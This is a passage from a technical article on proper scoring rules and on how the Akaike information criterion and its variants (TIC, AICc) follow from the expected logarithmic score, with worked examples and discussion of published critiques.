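If this is not zero, moving the sliver one way or the other lowers the expected penalty, and the score is improper. So *q*₁*s*′(1, *q*₁) must equal *q*₂*s*′(2, *q*₂), and the same must hold for every pair of outcomes and every belief *q*.

If *q*₁ stays fixed while *q*₂ varies, with a third outcome's probability adjusting to keep the total at 1, the left side does not change, so *q*₂*s*′(2, *q*₂) cannot change either. Repeating this with other values of *q*₁ and other pairs of outcomes shows that *q* × *s*′(*y*, *q*) equals the same constant, −*λ*, for every outcome and probability. The slope of the score is then −*λ*/*q*, so the score is −*λ* log *q* plus a term that depends only on the outcome. Parry and colleagues use the same kind of argument, in the calculus of variations, for continuous quantities.

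With only two outcomes, *q*₁ and *q*₂ sum to 1, so we cannot hold *q*₁ fixed while *q*₂ varies. The condition then links the two halves of the score at each *q* but does not determine their shape. The yes-or-no Brier score satisfies it, since both sides equal −2*q*(1 − *q*). Any score for a yes-or-no event is local, because the probability of what happened also fixes the probability of what did not. Locality therefore gives no reason to choose the logarithmic score over the Brier score for a rain forecast, and the theorem singles out the logarithmic score only when there are at least three outcomes.

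A weaker definition of locality also lets the score depend on the slope, curvature or higher derivatives of the density at the outcome. Parry and colleagues found many more proper scores of this kind. The simplest is the Hyvärinen score, which statisticians can calculate without knowing the constant that makes a density integrate to 1.

### Does it matter what the forecast said about other outcomes?

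Bernardo argued for locality on the grounds that only the probability near the true value should count when judging a scientist's conclusions. Gneiting and Raftery call this "subject to debate" and note that atmospheric scientists have argued for scores that take distance into account. Suppose two forecasters predict a temperature in whole degrees and the outcome is 20. One gave 20 degrees a probability of 10% and split the rest equally between 19 and 21. The other also gave 20 degrees 10% but put the remaining 90% on 0 degrees. Both have a logarithmic score of 2.303. The CRPS is 0.405 degrees for the first and 16.2 for the second, which is surely closer to how most people would judge them.

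The objection has less force for the smooth distributions that most statistical models produce. For a normal forecast with mean *m* and variance 1, an outcome *y* has a logarithmic score of 0.919 + (*y* − *m*)²/2. A near miss scores better than a distant one because the density is higher closer to the mean. The score still gives no direct credit for probability on neighbouring values, which matters for lumpy forecasts like the two above.

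Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, takes the opposite side and recommends always including the logarithmic score when evaluating probability forecasts. Du calls a score "implausible" if one forecast can score worse than another despite giving the outcome more probability by an arbitrarily large factor. This can't happen with the logarithmic score, because the forecast that gave the outcome more probability always has the lower penalty, by the logarithm of that factor. Du shows that the CRPS, the quadratic score and the spherical score are all implausible, and suspects that every non-local score is.

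One of Du's examples compares two forecasts with the same two-humped shape but different centres. With flat humps, which make the arithmetic easy, forecast A spreads its probability evenly over the intervals from −1.5 to −0.5 and from 0.5 to 1.5. Forecast B is A moved one unit to the right, so its left hump runs from −0.5 to 0.5. If the outcome is 0, A has zero density there and an infinite logarithmic score, while B has a density of 0.5 and scores 0.693. But A has the better CRPS, 0.417 to 0.542, because 0 is the median of A and a forecast's CRPS is always lowest when the outcome falls at its median. The two scores disagree in the same way for every outcome inside B's left hump. Du concludes that it is wrong to describe the CRPS as rewarding high probability near the outcome.

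This is a good argument against that description of the CRPS, but a weaker one against the score itself. The CRPS is strictly proper, so if outcomes came from B, B would have the better average score. A user whose losses grow with the distance between forecast and outcome may also be satisfied with A, because its possible values lie on average 1 unit from the outcome, compared with 1.125 for B. Bernardo limited the case for locality in a later textbook with Adrian Smith. According to Du, they recommend a local score for problems of "pure inference" and expect other scores to suit forecasts with a practical purpose, such as stock control.

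Du also argues that differences in logarithmic score are easier to interpret. If two forecasts differ by 0.693 in average logarithmic score, the better one gave the actual outcomes twice as much probability, on a geometric average. With logarithms to base 2, this difference is one bit of information. A difference in quadratic scores has no comparable meaning unless we know the true distribution.

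The logarithmic score also describes how a gambler's money grows. Suppose a bookmaker sets odds from a probability forecast, so that a dollar on the outcome *y* returns 1/*p*_B(*y*) dollars if *y* happens. A gambler with a different forecast divides all their money among the outcomes in proportion to the probabilities *p*_G(*y*). Whichever outcome happens, the bet multiplies the gambler's money by *p*_G(*y*)/*p*_B(*y*), so its logarithm grows by the bookmaker's logarithmic score minus the gambler's. Over Akaike's 100 days, a gambler who forecast 70% against a bookmaker who forecast 50% would have turned one dollar into about 3,700 dollars. The factor of 3,700 is the ratio of the two forecasts' likelihoods, and Good called the logarithm of this ratio the weight of evidence.

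### The price of calling something nearly impossible

The logarithmic score has no upper limit. The table compares it with the Brier score for a yes-or-no event. The third column gives the number of 50% forecasts that would add up to the same logarithmic penalty. Each 50% forecast has a penalty of 0.693, whether or not the event happens.

| Probability given to what happened | Logarithmic score | Equivalent number of 50% forecasts | Brier score |
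|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 2.303 | 3.3 | 0.81 |
| 1% | 4.605 | 6.6 | 0.9801 |
| 0.01% | 9.210 | 13.3 | 0.9998 |
| 0 | infinite | no equivalent | 1 |

A forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0.0001 and then sees it happen receives a logarithmic penalty of 9.21. Someone who knew nothing about 13 separate events and gave each a probability of 50% would receive a slightly smaller total penalty. From the 1% row to the 0.01% row, the logarithmic score doubles, while the Brier score hardly changes.

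The economist Reinhard Selten criticised the logarithmic score in 1998. As Du reports his view, anyone who uses the score accepts that small differences between small probabilities are very important, and that calling an improbable event impossible is "an unforgivable sin". If an event happens after one forecaster gave it a chance of one in a million and another gave it one in ten million, their scores differ by 2.303, the same as the difference between forecasts of 100% and 10%. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024), which explores other proper scores for training language models, repeats the complaint that the logarithmic score is unbounded and sensitive to small changes in the forecast.

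Du replies that forecasters should not report zero for anything that could happen. Mark Roulston and Leonard Smith had already advised them to replace zeros with small probabilities that reflect the uncertainty in the forecast itself. Du also appeals to insurance, where a probability of zero would mean free cover. This answers the point about zeros, but Selten's point about small probabilities depends on what the forecasts are for. Suppose an event has a 1% chance each day and a forecaster always says 0.01%. The average penalty for this error is 0.036 a day under the logarithmic score and 0.0001 under the Brier score. An insurer using these forecasts would price the risk at a hundredth of its true size, and so would want the logarithmic score, but the Brier score would be good enough for someone deciding whether to plan a picnic.

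Maximum likelihood can assign a probability of zero to an event that can happen. If none of 100 days was wet, the maximum likelihood estimate of the chance of rain is 0. The fitted model has a perfect total score of 0 on those days, but its score becomes infinite the first time it rains. When the true chance of rain is 1%, about 37% of samples of 100 days contain no wet day.

### Units, and comparing a model of *y* with a model of log *y*

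A density, unlike a probability, has units, so the logarithmic score of a continuous outcome depends on the unit of measurement. If heights follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.07 metres, the density at the centre is 5.70 per metre, and an outcome there has a logarithmic score of −1.74. In centimetres, the standard deviation is 7, the density is 0.057 per centimetre, and the same outcome scores 2.86. Changing from metres to centimetres divides every density by 100 and so adds log 100, or 4.605, to every score.

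The size of a logarithmic score for densities is therefore meaningless without its units, and so is the size of an AIC value. For 100 heights, the change to centimetres raises the total score by 460.5 and AIC by 921. These increases are the same for every model of the same data, so the differences between models do not change. Instruments record continuous quantities to limited precision, so the probability of a height recorded as 171 centimetres is roughly the density there times the width of the recording interval. That width is the same for all the models, so it cancels when their scores are compared.

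Du proves this for any smooth one-to-one change of variable. Such a change multiplies both forecasts' densities at the outcome by the same factor, which cancels when we subtract one logarithm from the other. Strimmer Lab adds that the Kullback-Leibler divergence is the only divergence from a proper score that stays the same under all such changes. The CRPS can reverse its ranking under such a change. Du compares two forecasts of wind speed before and after cubing the speed, as an engineer interested in wind power would. For observed speeds between 11.5 and about 11.9, one forecast has the better CRPS for speed and the other for power, even though cubing neither adds nor removes information.

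The invariance holds only if every model is scored as a forecast of the same quantity, and analysts can easily break this condition. They often take logarithms of a positive, skewed variable before fitting a model, and software then reports the log-likelihood of log *y*. Comparing that figure with the log-likelihood of a model fitted to *y* itself is like comparing metres with centimetres, except that the conversion factor differs from one observation to the next. If a model gives *z* = log *y* the density *g*(*z*), the density it implies for *y* is *g*(log *y*)/*y*, so

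$$-\log p(y)=-\log g(\log y)+\log y.$$

To put the model of log *y* on the same scale as the model of *y*, we have to add the sum of log *y*ᵢ over all observations to its total score, or twice that sum to its AIC.

Suppose the data are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. A normal distribution fitted to these values by maximum likelihood has a total logarithmic score of 20.34, and one fitted to their logarithms has a total of 4.27. Adding the sum of the logarithms, 16.30, puts the second total on the original scale and brings it to 20.57, slightly worse than the first. Both models have two parameters, a mean and a variance, so AIC penalises them equally. Without the correction, AIC favours the model of the logarithms by 32 points. With it, AIC favours the model of the original values by about half a point.

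## Deriving AIC from the expected logarithmic score

The total logarithmic scores of two models are comparable when both models forecast the same quantity, but on the data used for fitting, they still favour the larger model. In papers published in 1973 and 1974, Akaike proposed comparing the scores that the fitted models would get on new data, and showed how to estimate those scores without collecting new data. According to Cavanaugh and Neath, statisticians had until then chosen a model first and then used maximum likelihood to estimate its parameters. Akaike proposed doing both in one procedure.

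### Akaike's target

Let *y* stand for the whole data set of *n* observations and θ̂(*y*) for the maximum likelihood estimate from it. Imagine a second data set *y*′ of the same size, independent of the first and from the same source. Akaike's target is the average total logarithmic score of the fitted model on the second data set:

$$\mathrm{E}_{y}\,\mathrm{E}_{y'}\bigl[-\log p_{\hat\theta(y)}(y')\bigr].$$

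The inner average is over new data sets for one fitted model, and the outer average is over the data sets that could have produced the fit. Only *y*, the data used to fit the model, has to be collected. Burnham and Anderson (2004), in *Multimodel Inference*, call this double average the target of every selection method based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

If the observations are independent and come from the distribution *Q*, the target splits into two parts:

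$$n\,H(Q)+n\,\mathrm{E}_y\bigl[d(P_{\hat\theta(y)},Q)\bigr].$$

The unknown entropy *H*(*Q*) cancels when we compare any two forecasts of the same outcomes, so comparing two models leaves only the difference between their expected divergences from the truth. In the running example, the entropy is 1.419 per observation, or 141.9 for all 100, and the target for the free-mean model is 142.4, so only 0.5 of the target depends on the model.

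AIC estimates twice the target, and Burnham and Anderson attribute the doubling to "historical reasons". They have seen AIC values from −600 to 340,000. Because the entropy makes up most of these values, a difference of 10 between two models means the same whether their AIC values are 280 and 290 or 280,000 and 280,010.

### An exact calculation for 100 observations

In the running example we can calculate the target exactly. Twice the total logarithmic score of a normal forecast with mean *m* and variance 1 is 100 log(2π), or 183.8, plus the sum of squared errors Σ(*y*ᵢ − *m*)². Only the sum of squared errors depends on the forecast.

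With the true mean *μ** in place of *m*, each squared error averages 1, so the sum averages 100 on any data set. On the data used to compute it, the sample mean *ȳ* has a logarithmic score half a point higher than the true mean's on average, as shown earlier. This lowers the expected sum of squares by 1, to 99. On new data, the expected squared error around *ȳ* is the observation's own variance of 1 plus the estimate's variance of 1/100, so the expected sum is 100 × 1.01 = 101.

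| Mean of the forecast | Expected sum of squares, old data | Expected sum of squares, new data |
|---|---|---|
| True mean *μ** | 100 | 100 |
| Sample mean *ȳ* (free-mean model) | 99 | 101 |
| 0 (zero-mean model) | 100 + 100*μ**² | 100 + 100*μ**² |

The gap of 2 between the old and new data is AIC's penalty for one parameter. The zero-mean model has no gap and no penalty, because nothing in it depends on the data.

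In the table, the free-mean model predicts better when 101 is less than 100 + 100μ², which means the true mean is more than 0.1 away from zero. If the true mean is 0.05, the zero-mean model is wrong but still predicts better, with an expected sum of 100.25 against 101.

We don't know *μ** in practice, so we use the difference between the two AIC values, 100*ȳ*² − 2 in favour of the free-mean model. AIC therefore selects the free-mean model when the sample mean is more than 0.141 away from zero, which happens in about 16% of samples even if the true mean is 0. Since 100*ȳ*² averages 100*μ**² + 1, the AIC difference averages 100*μ**² − 1, which equals the free-mean model's true advantage on new data. A single sample can be far from this average. With a true mean of 0.3, the difference averages 8 and has a standard deviation of 6.2.

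Maier (2013) proves in *Information criteria for deciding between normal regression models* that the calculation is exact for every linear regression with normal errors of known variance. With *k* coefficients, the expected sums of squares, in units of the error variance, are *n* − *k* + *λ* on the old data and *n* + *k* + *λ* on the new data, where *λ* is the squared distance between the true means and the closest ones the model can produce. Because *λ* appears in both sums, the gap is 2*k* at any sample size, even for a model that has the means wrong. Suppose the true mean is 0.2 for the first 50 observations and −0.2 for the rest, while the free-mean model assumes a single mean. Then *λ* is 100 × 0.04 = 4, the two sums are 103 and 105, and the gap is still 2.

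### Splitting the optimism into three parts

Most models don't allow an exact calculation, but a similar argument works approximately in large samples. The aim is to find the **optimism**, the expected amount by which the fitted model's score on its own data looks better than its score on new data. Write *T*_*y*(*θ*) for the total logarithmic score of the distribution *P*_*θ* on the data set *y*. Write *θ** for the parameter value with the lowest expected score, so that no other member of the family is closer to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence. Adding and subtracting the scores of this best member gives

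$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{E}\bigl[T_{y'}(\hat\theta)-T_{y}(\hat\theta)\bigr]
={}&\mathrm{E}\bigl[T_{y'}(\hat\theta)-T_{y'}(\theta^*)\bigr] &&\text{(cost of estimation)}\\
&+\mathrm{E}\bigl[T_{y'}(\theta^*)-T_{y}(\theta^*)\bigr] &&\text{(sampling noise)}\\
&+\mathrm{E}\bigl[T_{y}(\theta^*)-T_{y}(\hat\theta)\bigr] &&\text{(gain from fitting).}
\end{aligned}$$

The loss from estimation is how much worse the estimate scores than the best member on new data. The gain from fitting is how much better the estimate scores than the best member on the data that produced it. In the running example, each is half a point. The loss is half the distance from 100 to 101, and the gain is half the distance from 99 to 100.

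The sampling noise averages to zero, because the best member doesn't depend on either data set and the two data sets have the same distribution. It can still be large in any one case. Kitagawa (2025) notes in *Information Criterion for the Gaussian and/or Laplace Distribution Models* that the variance of this noise grows in proportion to the number of observations. With 100 observations in the running example, its standard deviation is 10 points, while the optimism is 1 point. When we compare two similar models on the same data, most of this noise is common to both and cancels.

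### The second-order expansion

Two matrices determine the cost of estimation and the gain from fitting. With *k* parameters, each matrix has *k* rows and *k* columns.

- ***J*** is the curvature of the expected score at the best member. It describes how steeply the score gets worse as the parameters move away from *θ**.
- ***K*** is the covariance matrix of the slope of a single observation's score at *θ**. It describes how much individual observations disagree about which way the parameters should move.

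In symbols,

$$J=\left.\frac{\partial^2}{\partial\theta\,\partial\theta^{\mathsf T}}\,S(P_\theta,Q)\right|_{\theta^*},\qquad
K=\left.\operatorname{Cov}_Q\!\left[\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\bigl(-\log p_\theta(y_i)\bigr)\right]\right|_{\theta^*}.$$

For the free-mean model, an observation's score is a constant plus (*y*ᵢ − *μ*)²/2. The score's slope with respect to *μ* is *μ* − *y*ᵢ, which has variance 1, and its curvature is 1, so *J* = *K* = 1.

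Start with the cost of estimation. The expected score has its minimum at *θ**, so its slope there is zero, and a short move to θ̂ raises it by half the curvature times the squared distance. Over *n* new observations, the cost is approximately

$$\frac n2\,\mathrm{E}\bigl[(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^{\mathsf T}J\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)\bigr].$$

The total score on the old data has its minimum at θ̂, so moving from θ̂ to *θ** raises it by half its curvature times the squared distance between them. In a large sample that curvature is close to *nJ*, so the gain from fitting is approximately equal to the increase in expected total score on new data from using θ̂ instead of *θ**.

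It remains to find how far the estimate lands from the best member. Let *g* be the slope of the total score on the old data at *θ**. It is a sum of *n* independent slopes, each with mean zero and covariance *K*, so its covariance is *nK*. At θ̂ the slope is zero, which means that *g* + *nJ*(θ̂ − *θ**) is approximately zero. Solving for the error gives

$$\hat\theta-\theta^*\approx-\frac1n J^{-1}g,\qquad \operatorname{Cov}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac1n J^{-1}KJ^{-1}.$$

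The average of a quadratic expression such as the one above is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of *J* times this covariance. The factors of *n* cancel, so the cost and the gain each come to

$$\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}\bigl(J\,J^{-1}KJ^{-1}\bigr)=\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}\bigl(J^{-1}K\bigr),$$

and the optimism is approximately tr(*J*⁻¹*K*). With one parameter this is *K*/*J*. It doesn't depend on *n*, because more data make the estimate more accurate but also increase the number of observations over which its error counts.

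### Why the trace equals the number of parameters

If the model contains the true distribution, *J* and *K* are the same matrix. With one parameter, write *p*′ and *p*″ for the first and second derivatives of the density *p*_*θ* with respect to *θ*. The curvature of an observation's score is

$$\frac{\partial^2}{\partial\theta^2}(-\log p_\theta)=\left(\frac{p'}{p}\right)^2-\frac{p''}{p}.$$

Averaging both sides over outcomes from *p*_*θ* itself turns the left side into *J*. The first term on the right becomes the average squared slope, which is *K* because the slope has mean zero. The second term becomes the integral of *p*″. This integral is zero because every density in the family integrates to 1 and the derivatives of a constant are zero, so *J* = *K*.

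The same steps with partial derivatives show that the matrices are equal when there are several parameters. Then *J*⁻¹*K* is the identity matrix, which has *k* ones on its diagonal, and the optimism is *k*. Adding it to the fitted model's total score and doubling gives

$$\mathrm{AIC}=-2\log L(\hat\theta)+2k.$$

Burnham and Anderson object to the common claim that this penalty is arbitrary. Its size follows from the choice of the logarithmic score and from the assumption that the model contains the truth, or comes close to it. The averaging step used the model's own density, and *J* and *K* can differ if the assumption fails.

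### Takeuchi's criterion for misspecified models

In 1976 the statistician Kei Takeuchi kept the trace instead of replacing it with *k*. The resulting Takeuchi information criterion (TIC) adds 2 tr(*J*⁻¹*K*) to minus twice the maximised log-likelihood.

Suppose the free-mean model in the running example still assumes a variance of 1, but the true variance is 2. The curvature *J* is still 1, but the variance of the slope, *K*, is now 2. The optimism is therefore 2 points and the correct penalty is 4, twice that of AIC. The exact sums of squares, 198 on the old data and 202 on the new, also differ by 4.

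Something similar happens with counts, such as the number of birds at each of several sites. Poisson regression, the standard model for counts, assumes that the variance of each count equals its mean, but real counts often vary more. Lv and Liu (2010), in *Model selection principles in misspecified models*, derive the trace for generalised linear models, which include Poisson regression. For these models, *J* reflects the variance the model assumes and *K* the true variance. If every count has twice the variance the model assumes, the trace is 2*k*. AIC then adds 2 for an irrelevant predictor when it should add 4, and it selects such a predictor in about 32% of samples instead of 16%. More data won't help, because the models with and without the predictor both assume too little variance.

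Kitagawa measured the optimism by simulation for a normal model with unknown mean and variance. The data came from either a normal distribution or a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. The trace for this model is ½(1 + *μ*₄/*τ*⁴), where *μ*₄ is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean and *τ*² is the variance. It equals 2 for normal data and 3.5 for Laplace data. The last column of the table gives a bootstrap estimate. The bootstrap refits the model to random resamples of the data and compares each refit's score on its own resample with its score on the original data.

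| Data | *n* | Simulated optimism | AIC's value | Trace estimated from data | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 25 | 2.27 | 2 | 1.88 | 2.23 |
| Normal | 100 | 2.06 | 2 | 1.97 | 2.04 |
| Normal | 1,600 | 2.01 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Laplace | 25 | 3.87 | 2 | 2.59 | 3.43 |
| Laplace | 100 | 3.57 | 2 | 3.17 | 3.33 |
| Laplace | 1,600 | 3.50 | 2 | 3.47 | 3.48 |

On Laplace data, AIC understates the optimism by at least 1.5 points at every sample size. TIC would correct this if we knew the trace, but at 25 observations the estimated trace makes up only about a third of the shortfall. Estimates of the fourth moment from small samples are unstable and usually too low. On normal data, the estimated trace is slightly worse than AIC's fixed value of 2.

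Whether the shortfall matters depends on the competing model. If the alternative is a Laplace model, the best normal distribution scores worse than the true distribution by 0.072 per observation. The difference is 7.2 points at 100 observations and 116 at 1,600, so an error of 1.5 in the penalty matters little. At 20 observations, however, the difference is only 1.4 points, about the same size as that error. The loss in score from a wrong model grows with the sample size and the error in AIC's penalty doesn't, so TIC matters most when the candidates fit about equally well.

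Burnham and Anderson say that TIC needs quite large samples and that the trace is often close to *k* anyway, so they describe AIC as a "parsimonious approach to TIC". This is reasonable advice for small samples, but less so for counts with excess variance, where the error from using *k* is systematic. Lv and Liu estimate the trace by a bootstrap that starts from a deliberately large model, to avoid mistaking the model's misfit for noise. *Model Selection in High-Dimensional Misspecified Models* (Basu, Feng and Lv, 2014) extends the trace penalty to models whose number of parameters grows with the sample size. In its motivating example, the outcome depended on five predictors through curved functions. With linear models, 100 observations and 200 candidate predictors, AIC tended to select more than five. Part of that failure probably comes from searching through so many predictors, which the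 trace doesn't correct for.

### Small samples and AICc

Even when the model contains the truth, the optimism equals *k* only in large samples, unless the error variance is known. For example, suppose a normal model with unknown mean and variance is fitted to 25 observations. The fitted model divides each squared error by its estimate of the variance, which is the average squared error on the old data, so the 25 scaled squared errors on the old data always add up to 25. On 25 new observations, the unscaled squared errors add up to 26 times the true variance on average. The estimated variance tends to be too small, and dividing by it instead of the true variance inflates the sum by a factor of 25/22 on average. The scaled squared errors on new data therefore add up to 26 × 25/22 = 29.5 on average, so the correct penalty is 4.5 instead of AIC's 2*k* = 4.

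The corrected criterion, AICc, includes this effect:

$$\mathrm{AICc}=\mathrm{AIC}+\frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1},$$

where *k* counts every estimated parameter, including the variance. Nariaki Sugiura derived it for normal linear regression in 1978. Half its penalty for the 25 observations is 2.27, which matches Kitagawa's simulation. Burnham and Anderson recommend AICc unless there are more than about 40 observations per parameter in the largest model, and they blame much of AIC's reputation for overfitting on people who ignored this advice.

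The correction is large for the seven hominin species. For a straight line, which has two coefficients and a variance, the penalty rises from 6 to 14. It rises from 8 to 28 for the quadratic and from 10 to 70 for the cubic. For higher degrees the denominator is zero or negative, and AICc has no meaningful value. AIC is about 19 points lower for the degree-five polynomial than for the straight line, and it is minus infinity for degree six, because the curve passes through every point and the estimated variance is zero. The model that ignores body mass has the best AICc, about 2 points lower than the straight line's.

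The AICc correction applies only to models that estimate the error variance. Maier found that cosmologists had often applied it to measurements whose error bars gave the variances, where AIC's penalty is already exact. Maier's appendix lists ten such papers, seven of which include no comment on whether the correction affected their results.

Maier also studied regression models that both estimate the variance and have the wrong means. His paper concludes that the correct penalty then differs from AIC's by an amount that can grow with the sample size and swamp the penalty itself. This conclusion doesn't follow from the paper's own exact formula. The proof expands that formula in powers of *λ*, the measure of misfit, and the growing difference appears when the expansion stops after the first power. The later terms are just as large and cancel the growth. In full, with *c* = *λ*/*n* held fixed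 as the sample grows, the formula gives a penalty that approaches

$$\frac{2(k-1)}{1+c}+\frac{2+4c}{(1+c)^2}.$$

This is TIC's penalty for the model. It equals 2*k* when there is no misfit and falls towards zero as the misfit increases. Suppose half of 100 observations have a true mean of 1, the other half have a true mean of −1, and the error variance is 1. For a model with a single unknown mean and an unknown variance, the correct penalty is about 2.6, but AIC adds 4. AIC's penalty is too large here and was too small for the Laplace data, but the error stays bounded in both cases.

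### Averages of remainders

The large-sample derivation drops remainders that become negligible as the data accumulate, then takes averages as if the average remainder were negligible too. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Note on AIC and TIC for Model Selection*, point out that the second step doesn't follow from the first. A quantity that equals *n* with probability 1/*n* and is otherwise zero will almost always be zero in a large sample, but its average is always 1. According to Li and colleagues, the standard proofs, including the one in Burnham and Anderson's 2002 textbook, assume without proof that the remainders don't behave this way.

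In Akaike's rain example, the target that AIC estimates is infinite for the fitted model at every sample size. If the true chance of rain is 70%, all 100 days are wet with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. The fitted model then gives a dry day zero probability, so its score on a new dry day is infinite. Any positive probability of an infinite score makes the average infinite. The AIC value of 124.2 is still a sensible guide to how the forecast will do, because such a sample is too unlikely to matter in practice. Strictly, though, it estimates the average over the samples that don't lead to an infinite score.

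Li and colleagues give conditions that rule out such cases. The log-likelihood must have second derivatives that change gradually with the parameters, and the estimation error multiplied by √*n* must have a bounded fourth moment. Under these conditions, the average of TIC approaches the target. The average of AIC does too if *J* and *K* approach each other. The conditions also allow observations that depend weakly on earlier ones, as in Akaike's series of kiln measurements. The rain model does not meet them because its second derivatives grow without limit as the forecast approaches 0% or 100%.

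Smoothness of the individual scores matters less, because the definition of *J* above averages the scores first and differentiates afterwards. The Laplace density has a kink at its centre, but the average score is smooth, and the trace is 2 for Laplace data and π − 1, or 2.14, for normal data. Kitagawa instead differentiates first. The second derivative of the log density with respect to the centre is zero everywhere except at the kink, so averaging gives a matrix that has no inverse, and Kitagawa concludes that TIC is undefined for the Laplace model. In Kitagawa's own simulations with 1,600 observations, however, the optimism was close to the trace values above, at 2.02 for Laplace data and 2.12 for normal data.

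### Parameters that the data cannot identify

The derivation also requires a single best parameter value and an invertible matrix *J*. Both requirements fail if different parameter values give the same distribution, since the expected score is then flat in some direction. This is sometimes easy to fix. For example, a model whose mean is *a* + *b* has two parameters but describes the same distributions as the free-mean model, so we should count only one.

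Counting parameters doesn't give a reliable penalty if a parameter is identifiable for some true distributions and not for others. Suppose we look for a cycle in 100 observations, with a known variance of 1, by fitting a wave with unknown height, timing and frequency. If there is no cycle, the true height is zero, and every frequency gives the same distribution. Fitting then picks the frequency that best matches the noise.

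We can calculate a lower limit for the resulting optimism by considering only the 49 frequencies that complete between 1 and 49 whole cycles over the data. Fitting the height and timing for any one of them reduces the sum of squares by 2 on average. The 49 reductions are independent, and the largest averages 9.0. The expected sum of squares is therefore 91 on the old data and 109 on the new, a gap of about 18, whereas AIC adds 6 for three parameters. Allowing the frequencies in between can only widen the gap. If the data contain a strong cycle, one frequency clearly fits best, and a penalty of 6 is about right. The correct penalty therefore depends on whether there is a cycle, which is what the analyst is trying to find out. Mixture models, which describe data as a blend of several groups, have the same problem when the true number of groups is smaller than the number in the model.

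### The fitted model at hand

Akaike's target averages over all the data sets the model could have been fitted to, but an analyst has only one fitted model and may want to know how well it will predict. In the running example, twice the divergence of the fitted free-mean model over 100 new observations is 100(*ȳ* − *μ**)². This averages 1 across data sets, but it is only 0.25 if the sample mean is 0.35 and the true mean is 0.3. AIC adds the same penalty however close the estimate is to the true mean.

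Matsuda (2022), in *Inadmissibility of the corrected Akaike information criterion*, treats the score of the actual fitted model as the quantity to estimate. AIC is still exactly unbiased for normal regression with a known variance, as is AICc when the variance is unknown, but other estimates have a smaller mean squared error. For a single outcome variable, a known variance and *p* predictors, where *p* is at least 5, one such estimate subtracts

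$$\frac{2(p-4)\,\sigma^2}{\sum_i\hat y_i^2}$$

from AIC, where *σ*² is the error variance and the *ŷ*ᵢ are the fitted values. It improves on AIC whatever the true coefficients are, and most when they are small. Matsuda proves a similar result for AICc, and in simulations the improved estimates often selected variables better than AICc did.

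## Whether AIC is itself a strictly proper score

A strictly proper score evaluates a distribution stated before the outcome is known. AIC evaluates a family of distributions, using the same data to choose a member and to score it. If the family has only one member, there is nothing to choose, so AIC is a strictly proper score. Otherwise AIC estimates such a score, and an analyst can make the estimate look better than it should.

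### The argument for choosing the lowest AIC

The argument from strict propriety to AIC has four premises.

1. On average over new data, the true distribution has a better logarithmic score than any other forecast.
2. The difference between two forecasts' expected logarithmic scores equals the difference between their Kullback-Leibler divergences from the truth.
3. For each candidate, AIC estimates twice the fitted model's expected total logarithmic score on new data, without large bias.
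4. The purpose of choosing a model is to predict new data from the same source.

Gibbs' inequality proves that the true distribution has the best expected logarithmic score. Two forecasts differ in expected score by as much as they differ in Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth, because the truth's entropy adds the same amount to both scores. Neither result depends on how the candidate models were built. But the truth is rarely among the candidates, so ranking real models this way also means accepting Kullback-Leibler divergence as the measure of distance from the truth, and other proper scores measure that distance differently.

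The claim that AIC has little bias depends on assumptions about the data. Sober (2002), in *Instrumentalism, Parsimony, and the Akaike Framework*, lists the assumptions behind Akaike's proof. New data must come from the same process as the old, with the same distribution of the independent variables, and the parameter estimates must vary roughly normally from sample to sample. Sober concludes that the justification for preferring simpler models is empirical, because it holds only where these assumptions do.

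Even an unbiased estimate can be far from its target. Myrvold and Harper (2002), in *Model Selection, Simplicity, and Scientific Inference*, point out that AIC can vary more between samples than the models differ in average performance. In the running example with a true mean of 0.1, the zero-mean and free-mean models predict equally well, each with an expected sum of squares of 101 on new data. An analyst who picks the model with the lower AIC in each sample gets 101.2 on average, which is worse than using either model every time. The analyst picks the free-mean model when the sample mean is far from zero, and many of those sample means are also far from 0.1.

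Myrvold and Harper defend AIC in such cases on the grounds that it may still perform better on average than other methods. In the running example, an analyst using AIC has an expected sum of 100.6 if the true mean is 0, and never more than about 101.7. If the analyst always uses the zero-mean model, the expected sum has no upper limit, because it grows with the square of the true mean.

Proofs and simulations cannot settle the premise about the purpose of choosing a model, and philosophers of science disagree about it.

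### AIC with and without fitted parameters

A model with no fitted parameters has no penalty, so

$$\mathrm{AIC}=-2\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i),$$

which is exactly twice the total logarithmic score. Doubling a strictly proper score leaves it strictly proper. In the running example, a model that fixes the mean at *m* in advance has an expected AIC of 283.8 + 100(*m* − *μ**)², which is lowest only when *m* is the true mean.

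The definition of propriety requires a forecast fixed before the outcome, so it does not apply to AIC when parameters are fitted. AIC scores one member of a family of distributions, and which member it scores depends on the data.

If AIC is unbiased, the true distribution, entered as a one-member family, has a lower AIC on average than any other family, because no fitted model predicts new data better on average than the truth does. In the running example the truth averages 283.8 and the free-mean model 284.8. If AIC's penalty is too small, another family can have a lower average AIC than the truth. In the earlier example of a wave fitted to data without a cycle, the wave's AIC averages at least 3 points below that of the true distribution. Under a strictly proper score, a false forecast stated in advance can never do better on average than the true distribution.

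For normal linear regression with a known variance, AIC does match a proper score even with fitted parameters, as Dawid and Musio found in *Theory and applications of proper scoring rules*. The match uses the Hyvärinen score, which for a single quantity is

$$S(P,y)=\frac{d^2}{dy^2}\log p(y)+\frac12\left(\frac{d}{dy}\log p(y)\right)^2.$$

For a forecast of several quantities, the Hyvärinen score uses the sum of the curvatures and the sum of the squared slopes. In the free-mean model, if every value of the mean is equally plausible beforehand, averaging the density of the whole data set over all of them gives a single forecast for all 100 observations, proportional to exp(−½Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²). Its integral is infinite, but the Hyvärinen score doesn't require a finite one. The curvatures add up to −99 and the squared slopes to Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)², so twice the score is Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)² + 2 − 200. For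 the zero-mean model, twice the score is Σ*y*ᵢ² − 200. The difference between the two is exactly the difference in AIC, including the penalty of 2.

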